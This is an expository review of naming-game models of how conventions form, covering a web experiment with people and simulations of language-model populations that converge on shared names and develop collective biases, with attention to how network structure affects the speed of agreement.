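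Even in a well-mixed population, where no barrier separates the users of different words, weak commitment after a success is enough to block consensus. The outcome also depends on who commits. If only the hearer deletes its other words, and does so with certainty (β = 1), consensus still takes about N^1.5 games, so the speaker need not learn whether the hearer knew the word. If only the speaker deletes, the population sits exactly at its threshold even at β = 1. It then has no pull towards either word and agrees only through large chance fluctuations, as in the voter models, which takes about N² games.

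### People naming a face

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) tested a similar game on people recruited over the web. In each round, the software paired a player with one of their possible partners and showed both a picture of a face, which was the same in every round. Each had 20 seconds to type a name for it without seeing the other's answer. Both players earned $0.50 if the names matched and lost $0.25 if they didn't, though nobody's balance could fall below zero. They then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to another partner. Players didn't know how many people were in the group or how many they could meet, and they earned nothing for agreement beyond their own pair.

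The groups differed in who could meet whom. In the one-dimensional lattice, each player could meet only the two nearest players on each side. In the random network, each player had four possible partners, chosen at random. In the well-mixed groups, anyone could meet anyone.

| Who could meet | Group sizes | Average share using the most popular name |
|---|---|---|
| Four nearest players (lattice) | 24, 48 | 30% |
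| Four random players | 24, 48 | 33% |
| Everyone | 24, 48, 96 | 96% |

In some lattices, half of the pairs were matching by round 4, because players met the same few partners repeatedly. But the neighbourhoods had settled on different names, and after 25 rounds the success rate was still no higher than 75%. Random networks also split into competing groups. No name won more than 45% of the players in either kind of network.

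Well-mixed groups did worse at first, since players seldom met the same partner twice and couldn't build local habits. Then one name spread through each group of 24, passing 60% by round 12 and reaching everyone between rounds 20 and 22. The single group of 96 took a similar number of rounds to agree. The theory predicts that a group four times as large should need about twice as many rounds, but one trial is weak evidence about that.

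Two findings count against the idea that a famous name gave players a shared starting point, which would be another case of Schelling's salience. Players typed more different names than there were people in the group, sometimes more than twice as many. And when Centola and Baronchelli had groups of 24 choose from ten names, listed in a different random order for each player, the well-mixed group still agreed and the group on a lattice still didn't.

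In a survey after the game, every respondent from the well-mixed groups could give the winning name, but none knew how many people were using it. These players followed a convention without anything like the common knowledge that Lewis required.

Centola and Baronchelli also checked each choice against the rules of the naming game. In 95% of choices, players typed a name that would have been on their list if they had followed the rules exactly. This test is easy to pass with a long list but hard just after a match, when the list holds a single name. Simulated agents that followed the rules 95% of the time and otherwise chose at random reproduced the group results. The 95% figure pools all choices, so it isn't an estimate of β, but it suggests that people commit to a name that has just worked far more firmly than the threshold requires.

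The experiment could not show what would have happened with more time. Groups of 24 played about 25 rounds and groups of 48 about 30. In the model, random networks also form competing local groups early on, but they eventually reach consensus. The time this takes grows with group size much as it does in well-mixed groups. The random networks in the experiment may have needed only more rounds, while the lattices would have needed far more.

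## Do populations of language models form conventions the same way?

Agents in the minimal naming game follow a fixed rule, while people in Centola and Baronchelli's face-naming experiment had to find their own. Nobody programs a naming rule into language models, but they have learned from human writing that includes papers about naming games. When a population of them agrees on a name, the agreement may come from their interactions, or the models may be reproducing a result from their training data.

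### Twenty-four copies of one model

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, built populations of 24 agents, each population made of copies of a single model. The prompt describes a partnership game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2. In each round, both players pick one of ten letters at the same time. If the letters match, each player gains 100 points, and if not, each loses 50. The prompt also lists both players' choices and scores from up to five earlier rounds. The agent has to say which letter Player 1 should pick to maximize their own points.

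The program draws a new pair at random for each game, so an agent's Player 2 is nearly always a different agent from the one before. The prompt never mentions a population, and no agent earns anything for agreement beyond its own pair. The program reshuffles the list of letters every time so that no letter benefits from its position, and the model must name its letter before giving reasons.

The study used three of Meta's models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Populations of every model reached consensus, and all but those of Llama 2, the oldest, took no more than about fifteen population rounds. (In later work on the same game, a population round is as many games as there are agents, so each agent plays twice on average.) Success rose along much the same curve as in a naming game limited to ten words.

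Populations of 200 agents also agreed, in about as many games per agent as populations of 24. The rule that agreement takes √N games per agent assumes that agents invent their own words, so this result doesn't contradict it. When agents choose between only two words, the time grows with the logarithm of N, so going from 24 agents to 200 should lengthen it by only about two thirds.

### Unbiased agents, biased populations

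Some letters became the convention more often than others over many runs, so the letters weren't interchangeable. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, every population settled on A, because a single agent with an empty memory picks A far more often than any other letter. When they chose from ten letters that didn't include A, some letters still won more often than others, even for Llama 2 and Claude, whose agents showed no significant preference on their first move.

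To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues cut the pool to two letters, Q and M, and recorded what a Llama 3.1 agent did after each possible history. On its first move it chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. If that letter succeeded, the agent repeated it on its second move 99.4% of the time, and if it failed, the agent switched 97.3% of the time.

That habit alone can't produce agreement, because if a Q agent meets an M agent and both switch, the number of agents using each letter stays the same. Agreement depends on what agents do with longer histories, where Llama 3.1 treated the two letters differently.

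| Agent's last two rounds | Repeats its last letter if it was Q | Repeats its last letter if it was M |
|---|---|---|
| failure, failure | 15.2% | 54.9% |
| failure, success | 99.6% | 100% |
| success, failure | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| success, success | 98.9% | 99.9% |

An agent with no preference between the letters would have equal numbers in the two columns. In every row, Llama 3.1 was more likely to stick with M than with the other letter, and the gap was widest after two failures, when the history gives the least guidance. Averaged over the eight histories, it chose M 56.3% of the time on its third move. M then appeared in more successes, which further strengthened the preference for it. All four models came to favour one of the two letters in this way, though none had a significant preference at the start.

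The preference doesn't come only from instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The same researchers tested a version of Llama 3.1 without this training and reported the results in the supplement to their preprint, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024). They replaced the letters with random six-character strings and used only pairs for which the model had no initial preference. A strong bias still appeared by the second move.

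### Are the models repeating what they have read?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions are emergent. Data leakage means testing a model on material it saw in training. They gave 14 models the rules of the game, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the final convergence. The agents might therefore be reproducing a known result from their training data.

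They also point to a line of the simulation code that reduces an agent's list of names to the winning name after a success, as in the naming game. If the program removes the alternatives, we should expect the agent to repeat the winning name.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, call this pruning a standard part of the game. They argue that it treats all names alike, so it can't explain why some win more often. Later simulations, described below, provide better evidence because the agents have no lists to prune, only a memory of recent rounds, and nearly all of those populations still agree on a name.

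The reply to the leakage objection is that agents following GPT-4.1's advice to lock in their first successful name would stop the population from agreeing, because different pairs succeed with different names. The researchers also asked eight models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. This is weak evidence, since the prompt describes the game that way. The table above is stronger evidence, because a Llama 3.1 agent that had succeeded with a letter and then failed with it gave it up at least 84% of the time, so it was not following the advice to lock in.

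Two other results fit badly with the idea that the models are reciting the naming-game literature. A few agents that always use a rival name can overturn an established one, which shouldn't happen if the others are just following the textbook strategy of sticking with a convention. And some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned a letter that everyone was using and moved to the other, even though no agents had been set to always use it. Nothing in the literature would lead a model to do that, or to prefer M to Q.

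The two readings are partly compatible. Training text may well have taught the models to repeat what works and to switch after a failure, but it can't have taught them which letter 24 copies of Llama 3.1 will settle on.

Several tests could help separate the two readings. Barrie and Törnberg suggest using an entirely new game, though someone would first have to devise one worth studying, or using a model whose training data the researchers control. The cleanest comparison would be to train one model on text without game theory and another on the full text, then have both play the game. Barrie and Törnberg also mention sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts and might show whether a representation of coordination games is active during play. If one is, researchers could suppress it and see whether populations still agree. An easier test would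 be to give agents invented histories in which the textbook advice keeps failing. Disguising the names is not enough, in Barrie and Törnberg's view, because models can still recognise the game from its payoffs. Recognising the game also doesn't prove that a model relies on what it knows about it, and the reply concedes that this is hard to test conclusively.

### The payoff does much of the work

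*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) raises a different objection, which would hold even if the models had never read about a coordination game. The experimenter tells the agents to maximize points and awards points for matching. Formal models going back to Steels already show that agents with such an incentive form conventions. The experiment therefore shows that language models can sustain a convention when given an incentive, but not what conventions they would form without one.

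They propose three tests for whether a group has a norm. Behaviour must become more uniform across the group. The uniformity must depend on the members' power to help or hurt one another, so that it disappears if they lose that power, unless they have already internalized the norm. And repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to end differently. They think the letter game passes all three, though the third only weakly because of the collective bias. But they judge the second test from the game's design, since nobody ran the game without payoffs. Doing so would also be relevant to the leakage dispute, because if agents who earn nothing for matching still converge, the tendency must come from their training or from the wording of the prompt.

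The same objection applies to people, since Centola and Baronchelli paid participants $0.50 for a match. Anagnou and Salge reply that researchers know much about what people care about outside the laboratory but very little about the equivalent for language models. If a purchasing agent is told to get a good deal but its training also inclines it to help the seller, it has no score to maximize, so nobody can use a payoff table to predict the conventions among many such agents.

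### Large groups have only one outcome

A population of 24 can still settle on either word. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint and colleagues simulated larger populations without running a model for every move. With two words and a memory of up to five rounds, an agent can be in only 1,365 states. They prompted the model with each state and stored the probability it gave to each word. A simulated agent then looks up its current state and draws a word from the stored probabilities.

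The shortcut seems sound. In a check on 64 memory states with Microsoft's Phi-4, the stored probabilities differed significantly from the model's actual choices in four cases, about as many as chance would produce. Full games with the real models gave similar results.

The experiments used Phi-4, GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1, with eleven pairs of words likely to reveal social biases, such as "man" and "woman" or "old" and "young". In populations of 24, interaction could strengthen the agents' initial preference, create one where single agents had none, or reverse it. A single Llama agent leans towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", populations of QwQ and Phi-4 favoured "her" while populations of GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference.

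As a population of language models grows, the same word becomes the convention more and more often. Above some size, it becomes the convention whenever the population agrees on one. That size was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White".

A rough calculation shows why larger populations are more predictable. Suppose each agent's first choice is a coin toss, but the model's habits slightly favour one word, which wins whenever it gets more than 48% of the first choices. Among 24 agents, that word's share of first choices typically strays about ten percentage points from 50%, so it falls below 48% in about 42% of runs. Among 10,000 agents, the share typically strays by half a point and falls below 48% about once in 30,000 runs. Luck also affects later choices, but it averages out in the same way. The symmetric naming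 game never becomes predictable like this, because its tipping point is exactly 50% and each of two words wins half the time however large the population.

Flint and colleagues also calculated how an infinitely large population would behave by tracking the share of agents in each memory state. Agreement on a word is stable if a few agents with other histories would return to it. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs, so the losing word could have lasted if the population had started there. For Llama, this was true of only two pairs. In most of the others, a population that had agreed on the losing word would drift away from it, much as the Llama 3.1 populations in the letter game abandoned a letter on their own.

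Large Llama populations often failed to agree on one word from the pairs less/more and old/young. For less and more, agreement on either word is unstable. For old and young, agreement on one word is unstable and agreement on the other is at the boundary of stability. Both words then stay in use indefinitely. The naming game has a similar mixed state when agents seldom commit to a word after a success, but there the experimenter sets the degree of commitment. Here the mixed state results from how the model responds to particular words, and populations of the same model readily agree when the words are he and she. In these simulations any agent could meet any other. Limiting which agents can meet, using an interaction graph, can move some populations out of the mixed state.

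Anagnou and Salge conclude that a convention in a population above the critical size is no longer a norm, because repeated runs can't end differently. Lewis's condition is easier to meet. It requires only that an alternative would have worked as well, which is true of the losing word for GPT-4o and Phi-4. The stricter test may be more useful in practice, because it shows whether the group's history or the model's habits determined the word.

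### One yes or no at a time

These studies treat the model's choice as a single step. De Nobili and colleagues examine that step more closely in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*. They kept the word lists of the minimal naming game, but instead of checking whether the speaker's word is on the listener's list, the program asks a language model for a yes or a no. A yes counts as a success and a no as a failure, whether or not the word is on the list.

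Two numbers then describe a listener, the probability π that it says yes when the word is on its list and the probability φ that it says yes when the word isn't. The original game has π = 1 and φ = 0, and the version with half-committed agents has π = β and φ = 0. Suppose an agent with only ka meets one with both ka and mo. We want the change in ka's lead, which is the number of agents with only ka minus the number with only mo.

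| Event | Chance | Change in the lead of ka |
|---|---|---|
| ka agent says ka, listener says yes | π/2 | +1 |
| agent with both says ka, listener says yes | π/4 | +1 |
| agent with both says mo, listener says no | (1 − φ)/4 | −1 |
| agent with both says mo, listener says yes | φ/4 | −3 |

In the last row, the listener replaces ka with mo and the speaker also drops ka, so the lead falls by three. The average change is (3π − 2φ − 1)/4, so a lead grows only if π is greater than (1 + 2φ)/3. When φ = 0, this threshold is 1/3, as before. If listeners accept half of all unfamiliar words, they must recognise familiar ones more than two thirds of the time for a lead to grow.

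De Nobili and colleagues measured both rates for three small models in populations of 150, while varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

| Model | Yes to a word on the list (π), lowest to highest temperature | Yes to a word not on the list (φ) | Effect of higher temperature on time to consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.0 to 0.55 | up to 0.50 early on | about four times longer |
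| Mistral, 7 billion | about 1 throughout | at most about 0.15, soon zero | none |
| Phi-3, 14 billion | 0.75 to 0.30 | near zero | no clear trend |

Phi-3 is the one model that does not fit the threshold. At the highest temperature its π falls just below 1/3, yet its populations agreed, presumably because 150 agents are few enough for chance to overcome a weak pull back towards a tie. At the lowest temperature π is 0.75, well above the threshold, but the population had still not agreed after 175,000 games. This contradicts the abstract's claim that consensus is always reached. The agents had accumulated up to about 34 words each, compared with about six under the √N/2 estimate for the original game. The two rates are averages over lists of all lengths, so they can hide differences in how a listener behaves when its list is long.

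The wording of the question put to the listener is a weakness. The prompt shows the listener its words and asks "Do we add w to the list?", where w is the word being checked, but the program interprets a yes as meaning that the word was already there. A listener that took the question literally would say yes to new words and no to familiar ones, the reverse of what the game needs. The researchers tried only this wording, and they acknowledge that others would be equally legitimate and could change both rates. The wording doesn't affect the form of the condition, but it may affect how each model in the table behaves.

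### Naming things that have no name

Language models learn associations with letters and English words during training. Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these associations in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*. They generated pictures of imaginary creatures, rocks and artefacts, and had agents invent names for them. Each name had to be three syllables from a set of 45, which allows 91,125 names, and the program rejected English words.

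An agent in this study combines a language model (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b) with an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a private memory that links those numbers to names. In each round, a speaker chooses a picture and a name for it. The hearer sees the picture but not the name, and tries to give the same name. Both then learn whether they matched and what the other said, and can revise their vocabularies. An agent's confidence in a name rises by 0.25 after a match and falls by 0.20 after a mismatch. In the terms used here, this is a naming game with several objects, because the hearer never has to work out which picture the speaker means, though the researchers call it a referential game.

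In one run with five agents and five pictures, the first match came in round 35 and the last failure in round 165. By round 200, all five agents agreed on one name for each picture. Further runs used 2 to 20 agents and 3 to 10 pictures, with 20 runs of each combination. Every combination reached 95% agreement, measured by comparing how confident pairs of agents were in each name.

| | Agents | Pictures | Rounds to 95% agreement | Turns per agent per picture |
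|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2 | 3 | 16 ± 9 | about 5 |
| Slowest | 20 | 10 | 4,572 ± 472 | about 46 |

The slowest combination took about 285 times as many rounds. Most of that increase is unavoidable, because more agents have to learn more names and only two play in each round. After adjusting for this, as the last column does, each agent still needed about nine times as many turns on each picture. As in the original naming game, the number of names first grew as agents invented competing ones, then fell to one per picture in most runs.

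No agent could have read these names anywhere, so the models can't simply be agreeing on a familiar word. Barrie and Törnberg's objection still applies, since a model could recognise the game. The agents also start with a good deal in common. They all use the same language model and the same fixed image encoder, so two agents that look at the same picture get identical numbers and only have to agree on what to call it.

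## How does the interaction graph affect the speed and reach of agreement?

In a well-mixed population, a word can pass from any agent to any other in a single game. If agents interact only with their neighbors on a graph, a word has to spread link by link, and distant parts of the population may agree on different words before any word has crossed between them.

An agent's degree is the number of partners it can meet, and a hub is an agent whose degree is far above average. The path length between two agents is the smallest number of links connecting them. An agent's clustering is the share of pairs of its partners that can also meet each other.

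Suppose 48 people stand in a ring and each can meet the two nearest on either side, as in Centola and Baronchelli's lattice. Everyone has four partners, so the degree is 4. Three of the six pairs among a person's partners can meet, so clustering is 0.5. The average path length is 6.4. If each person instead has four partners chosen at random, clustering is close to zero and the average path length is about 3. Doubling the population roughly doubles the average path length in the ring but adds less than one link in the random network. A graph whose path length grows as slowly as the random network's has the small-world property.

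### Why a lattice is slow

Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2006), in *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games*, studied the minimal naming game on lattices, where agents sit in a line, a square grid or a higher-dimensional equivalent and can meet only their nearest neighbours. Agreement starts sooner there than in a well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone. In a ring of 1,000 agents only 1,000 pairs can meet, compared with 499,500 in a well-mixed population, so the same pairs soon play again and often succeed. Small patches of neighbours form, each agreeing on its own word.

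Games inside a patch always succeed and change nothing, so only games at the borders matter. When two agents on either side of the border between a ka patch and a mo patch play each other, the listener adds the speaker's word and then has both. If its next game is with a neighbour that has only one of the words, both agents end up with just the neighbour's word three quarters of the time, as in a well-mixed population. In the remaining quarter, the neighbour adds the other word and the border becomes two agents wide. Borders therefore stay thin. Baronchelli and colleagues calculated that a border contains no agent with both words 59% of the time, one such agent 34% of the time, and two or more only 7% of the time. Their simulations gave nearly the same figures.

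A border between two patches is equally likely to move either way. An agent between a patch of 900 and a patch of 100 has one neighbour on each side, so the larger patch lacks the advantage that a more common word has in a well-mixed population. The border's typical distance from its starting point therefore grows only as the square root of time. At the measured rate, it typically takes about 230 population rounds to move ten places and about 23,000 to move a hundred.

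When two borders meet, the patch between them disappears. The surviving patches grow, and after t games their typical size is about √(t/N). Consensus on a line requires a single patch of N agents, so t has to reach about N³. On a lattice with d dimensions, a patch needs to extend only N^(1/d) agents in each direction, which gives

t ≈ N^(1 + 2/d).

The formula gives N² for a square grid, and the simulations agreed with it in two and three dimensions. In four dimensions it gives N^1.5, the same as for a well-mixed population, and it doesn't apply above four dimensions.

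On a square grid the borders tend to move. An agent at the tip of a bulge has more neighbours outside its patch than inside, so bulges flatten and small patches shrink. Straight borders do not have this tendency. *Phase transition and fast agreement in Naming Game* (2013) reports that stripe-shaped patches form in the ordinary game and slow it down.

Early local success also keeps the agents' lists short. An agent on a lattice hears only the few words that reach its neighbourhood, and successful games soon delete most of them. At the peak, the total number of words held by all N agents is proportional to N, compared with N^1.5 in a well-mixed population. (The paper's abstract gives N as the scaling of memory per agent, but according to its text this is the total.) Memory per agent on the lattice therefore does not depend on population size. However, agreement takes longer, because agents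 who settle early with their neighbours create patches that only the slow movement of borders can remove.

### Shortcuts and hubs

A few long links remove most of this delay. In *Agreement dynamics on small-world networks*, Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues (2006) started from a ring in which each agent had eight neighbours, then reconnected each link to a random agent with probability p, for values of p up to 0.08. At first the patches grow as they would on the ring. The shortcuts are typically about 1/p agents apart, so a patch seldom contains one until it has grown to that size, which takes about N/p² games. Words can then spread directly between distant patches, and consensus takes about N^1.4 games in total instead of N³. This holds as long as p is much larger than 1/N, so that the ring has many shortcuts.

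Shortcuts slow the growth of patches at first. The border of a patch tends to get stuck near the end of a shortcut because the agent there keeps meeting a partner from a distant patch. More agents then hold several words, and the final jump to a single word starts earlier, while the patches are still smaller.

*Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* (2006), from the same group, studied graphs without an underlying ring. In some, every pair of agents was equally likely to be linked. Others were scale-free, meaning that the number of agents with degree k falls as a power of k, so a few hubs have very many links. On both kinds of graph, populations of 1,000 to 50,000 agents with an average degree of 4 again needed about N^1.4 games to reach agreement. The table compares how the requirements grow with the population, which is all these exponents describe.

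| Graph | Games to consensus | Words on all lists at the peak | Games per agent in a population 100 times larger | Words per agent in a population 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | N³ | N | 10,000 times as many | same |
| Square grid | N² | N | 100 times as many | same |
| Small-world, random, scale-free | N^1.4 | N | 6 times as many | same |
| Well-mixed | N^1.5 | N^1.5 | 10 times as many | 10 times as many |

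The third row doesn't show that sparse graphs reach agreement faster than well-mixed populations, because the exponent is uncertain by about 0.1, and Dall'Asta and colleagues suspect that the true value is 1.5 with a logarithmic correction. At a fixed population size, raising the average degree from 4 to 8 and then 16 brought agreement sooner but made the lists longer.

Raising the clustering while keeping the number of links the same shortened the agents' word lists and slowed agreement, because a link that closes a triangle among neighbours can't carry a word to a distant part of the graph.

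Baronchelli gives two general rules. Limiting the number of partners each agent has keeps memory use low, and short paths between agents make agreement fast. The second rule has exceptions. Trees, in which only one route joins any two agents, can have very short paths, yet agreement on them is slow. This is because the borders between areas using different words get stuck at the branching points. Dall'Asta and colleagues found similar delays on graphs built from units nested inside larger units. On graphs made of tightly knit groups with single links between them, each group can keep its own word for a very long time.

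The longest word list an agent holds grows as the square root of its degree, so hubs collect words from the many neighbourhoods they connect and pass them on. The speed of agreement depends on how the simulation picks a pair. If it picks a random agent to speak and then a random neighbour to listen, the listener is quite likely to be a hub. Reversing the roles, so that hubs mostly speak, made 10,000 agents agree much faster, because hubs then spread their own words and change them less often.

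### Language-model policies on four graphs

Agents based on language models have preferences and short memories, so the same graphs could affect them differently. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, tested this with 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agents. The agents drew their words from probabilities that Flint and colleagues had stored for the same four models, eleven pairs of words and five-round memory, so no language model ran during the games. Each agent remembered which words it and its partners chose but not who the partners were.

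Each population played on one of four graphs.

| Graph | Degrees | Average degree with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (well-mixed) | everyone can meet everyone | 9,999 |
| Strong hubs | at least 4, number of agents falls as k^−2.5 | 8.64 |
| Weak hubs | at least 4, number of agents falls as k^−5 | 4.76 |
| Regular | exactly 4, partners random | 4 |

With 10,000 agents, the best-connected agents in the strong-hub graph have up to 100 partners, while half the population has four or five. In the weak-hub graph, 84% of agents have four or five partners.

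Passaro and colleagues ran each combination of model, word pair, graph and size 1,000 times, or 300 times for the largest populations. They counted a population as agreed once more than 98% of recent games succeeded. This criterion measures how often games succeed, not whether all agents use the same word, but here the two nearly coincide. If the agents on a random graph of degree 4 were split evenly between the two words, far more than 2% of the links would join agents with different words.

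QwQ, GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents generally reached agreement fastest on the complete graph, followed by graphs with strong hubs, graphs with weak hubs, and the regular graph. The delay varied greatly between word pairs. Among 10,000 QwQ agents, agreement on the regular graph took 1.3 times as long as on the complete graph for "Mexican" and "American", and 12.2 times as long for "she" and "he". The delay shrank when agents had more partners. With 16 partners each, no QwQ pair took more than 1.8 times as long as on the complete graph, and with 256, none took more than 1.05 times as long.

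Llama broke the pattern on eight of its nine pairs, leaving aside the two on which its large well-mixed populations never agree. In three of the eight, the graph made no detectable difference, and in another three the order was reversed, with the sparsest graph fastest. A possible reason is that, for most Llama pairs, Flint and colleagues found agreement on only one of the words to be stable. Patches that use the other word would then dissolve by themselves, without a border having to cross them. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word is stable, so such patches can last and delay agreement across the population.

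Memory length might change these rankings too. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) tested groups of 16 live language-model agents and found that how many rounds the agents remembered affected on which kind of graph they settled faster.

Hubs in the strong-hub graph reached a given success rate only slightly sooner than other agents. When a simulation picks links at random, an agent plays in proportion to its number of partners, so the best-connected agents (36 to 100 partners) played about 12.6 times as many games as the least connected (four or five). If an agent's success depended only on its own practice, the least connected would have taken 12.6 times as long to reach the same success rate, but they typically took about 1.5 times as long. Success therefore depends mostly on how close the whole population is to agreement, and a hub can't settle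 on a code while its many partners still disagree.

### Reshuffling the partners

In a sparse graph, unlike a well-mixed population, agents have unequal numbers of partners and keep meeting the same ones. Passaro and colleagues separated these two differences with a control that kept each agent's number of links but redrew all the links before each game, so no two agents met often enough to influence each other in particular.

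On the strong-hub graph with 10,000 agents, 42 combinations of model and word pair always reached agreement. Reshuffling made agreement faster in 31 of them, slower in three, and no different in eight. It cut the typical time by 14%, and by 45% for the ten slowest combinations. Stable partners did help the least connected agents early on, since these agents took 15% longer to reach a 60% success rate with reshuffling, while hubs took only 4% longer. As on a lattice, though to a lesser degree, a few agents who keep meeting can agree quickly among themselves, and the population then has to undo many such agreements.

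In a regular graph, every agent has the same degree, so reshuffling partners makes it indistinguishable from a well-mixed population, as Passaro and colleagues showed mathematically. QwQ's twelvefold delay on "she" and "he" must therefore come entirely from stable partners. Once its memory is full, an agent with four partners and a five-round memory always remembers at least two games with the same partner. This almost never happens in a well-mixed population of 10,000.

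### When stable partners make agreement possible

When large populations of Llama agents choose between "young" and "old", or between "more" and "less", they stay in a mixed state if the population is well-mixed but reach agreement on some sparse graphs.

| Graph | young/old, 1,000 agents | young/old, 5,000 or more | more/less, 1,000 agents | more/less, 5,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
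| Strong hubs | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weak hubs | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Regular | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0% |

For "young" and "old", the typical time to agreement on the regular graph rose only from 64 rounds with 1,000 agents to 79 with 100,000, while on the weak-hub graph it rose from 108 to 267. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links on these two graphs, no run reached agreement on either pair at any size. Reshuffling doesn't prevent agreement in itself, because populations choosing between "White" and "African", which agree when well mixed, still agreed under it. The runs that failed therefore needed the original links, even though such links usually delay consensus.

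The control doesn't show how stable partners produce agreement, but results from small populations suggest a possible explanation. Well-mixed Llama populations of 100 agents do agree on "young" or "old", after 187 rounds on average, because chance can carry so few agents out of the mixed state. With 200 agents, it takes 2,160 rounds. On the regular graph, the averages are 38 rounds for 100 agents and 51 for 200. A few agents who keep meeting one another may behave like a very small population, which chance can easily tip towards one word, and that word could then spread. Reshuffling would prevent such groups from forming.

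Extra partners weaken the effect, as this explanation predicts. Among 200 agents choosing between "young" and "old", the time to agreement rose steadily with degree, and at degree 13 it was halfway to the well-mixed value on a logarithmic scale. Agreement mostly failed on the strong-hub graph, but that graph has both more links and larger hubs, so comparing the four graphs can't show which caused the failure.

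In almost every setting, agents struggled to agree on "more" and "less". With 1,000 agents, only a tenth of runs on the regular graph reached agreement, after a median of 508 rounds, and no larger population agreed on any graph. The paper sets a limit of 100,000 rounds in its methods but seems to give 1,000 beside these results. If agreement came at random moments within a limit of 1,000 rounds, the median would be near 500, so some of the failed runs at this size may have been stopped too soon.

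### When the graph changes the winner

In the 42 combinations that reached consensus in every run on every graph, the graph usually didn't change which word won. The two exceptions were both GPT-4o pairs, "he"/"she" and "tall"/"short". On the complete graph, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with more, but on the regular graph "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. "Tall" won at least 99.5% of runs on the complete graph, but "short" won at least 94.5% on the regular graph and between 54% and 88% on the weak-hub graph.

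The reversals grew stronger in larger populations, whereas they would have faded if chance were responsible. Agreement on either word is stable for GPT-4o, so the outcome depends on which word gets ahead early. An agent that keeps hearing from the same four partners builds up different histories from one that meets strangers, and the model's stored probabilities vary with the history. That may be enough to change which word gets ahead. Passaro and colleagues note that nobody has observed such a reversal, or a graph that makes agreement possible, in groups of people.

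## When does a connected population settle into groups with different codes?

A population can keep several codes as long as most of each agent's partners use its code, even when a chain of partners links every agent to every other.

### Two groups of eight

Suppose sixteen agents play for the payoffs of the letter game, 100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch. They form two groups of eight. Each agent can meet the seven others in its group and one agent in the other group, a different one for each. The first group has agreed on ka and the second on mo. If an agent meets its eight partners equally often, its average payoffs are

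keeping its word: 7/8 × 100 − 1/8 × 50 = 81.25

switching: 1/8 × 100 − 7/8 × 50 = −31.25.

No agent gains by switching words alone, although all sixteen would earn 100 if either group adopted the other's word. With these payoffs, an agent should keep using its current word whenever more than half of its partners use it. An agent with seven partners in its own group would therefore do better by keeping its current word even if it had six partners in the other group.

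The graph has 56 links inside the groups and 8 between them. Agents from different groups never use the same word, so 87.5% of games succeed. That success rate overstates how close the population is to consensus, because two agents drawn at random from the whole population use the same word only 47% of the time.

### Permanent splits and long-lived ones

How long the split lasts depends on how the agents learn. Under myopic best reply, a standard rule in economics, each agent picks the word that most of its partners used in the last round. The split is permanent as long as nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three ka agents say mo by mistake in the same round. Only three of each one's eight partners say mo, so all three go back to ka. If four make the mistake, each has four partners saying ka and four saying mo, and stays with mo because of the tie. The other four ka agents each have five partners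 who say mo, so they switch too. If every agent errs 1% of the time, four or more members of the same group err together about once in 740,000 rounds.

Another common rule is to copy the partner with the highest score. Here all sixteen agents score the same, so nobody changes. But if one ka agent says mo by mistake, the other seven ka agents match only six of their eight partners. Each of them has a partner in the mo group who still matches seven of eight, so each copies that partner and switches to mo, which ends the split.

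| Learning rule | Split between the two groups | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to partners' last words | permanent without mistakes | four mistakes in one group in the same round |
| Copying the most successful partner | permanent without mistakes | one mistake |
| Minimal naming game | temporary | chance, sooner or later |
| Repeating the last word heard (voter model) | temporary | chance, sooner or later |

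A finite population that plays the naming game always agrees eventually, for the same reason that a well-mixed one does, but this can take a very long time. Palombi and Toti (2016), in *Topological aspects of the multi-language phases of the Naming Game*, studied populations of several communities, each of which starts with its own word. They showed that the split becomes permanent in infinitely large communities if there are at most about 10–20% as many links between communities as within them.

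The limit arises because games between groups keep producing agents who know both words, and games within a group usually return them to that group's word alone. In two large, equal groups, the share of agents holding both words during the split is c/(1 − 2c), where c is the share of games played between the groups. As c rises, so does this share, and a small lead for either word can start to grow.

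Solving the equations for this case gives a limit of c = 11.7%, or 0.132 outside partners for each inside partner. Large groups therefore eventually agree if agents have seven inside partners for each outside partner (12.5%), but stay split if they have eight (11.1%). Under best reply, by contrast, groups stay split until half of an agent's partners are outside its group. Groups of eight are so small that under the naming game chance would probably end the split whether c is above or below the limit.

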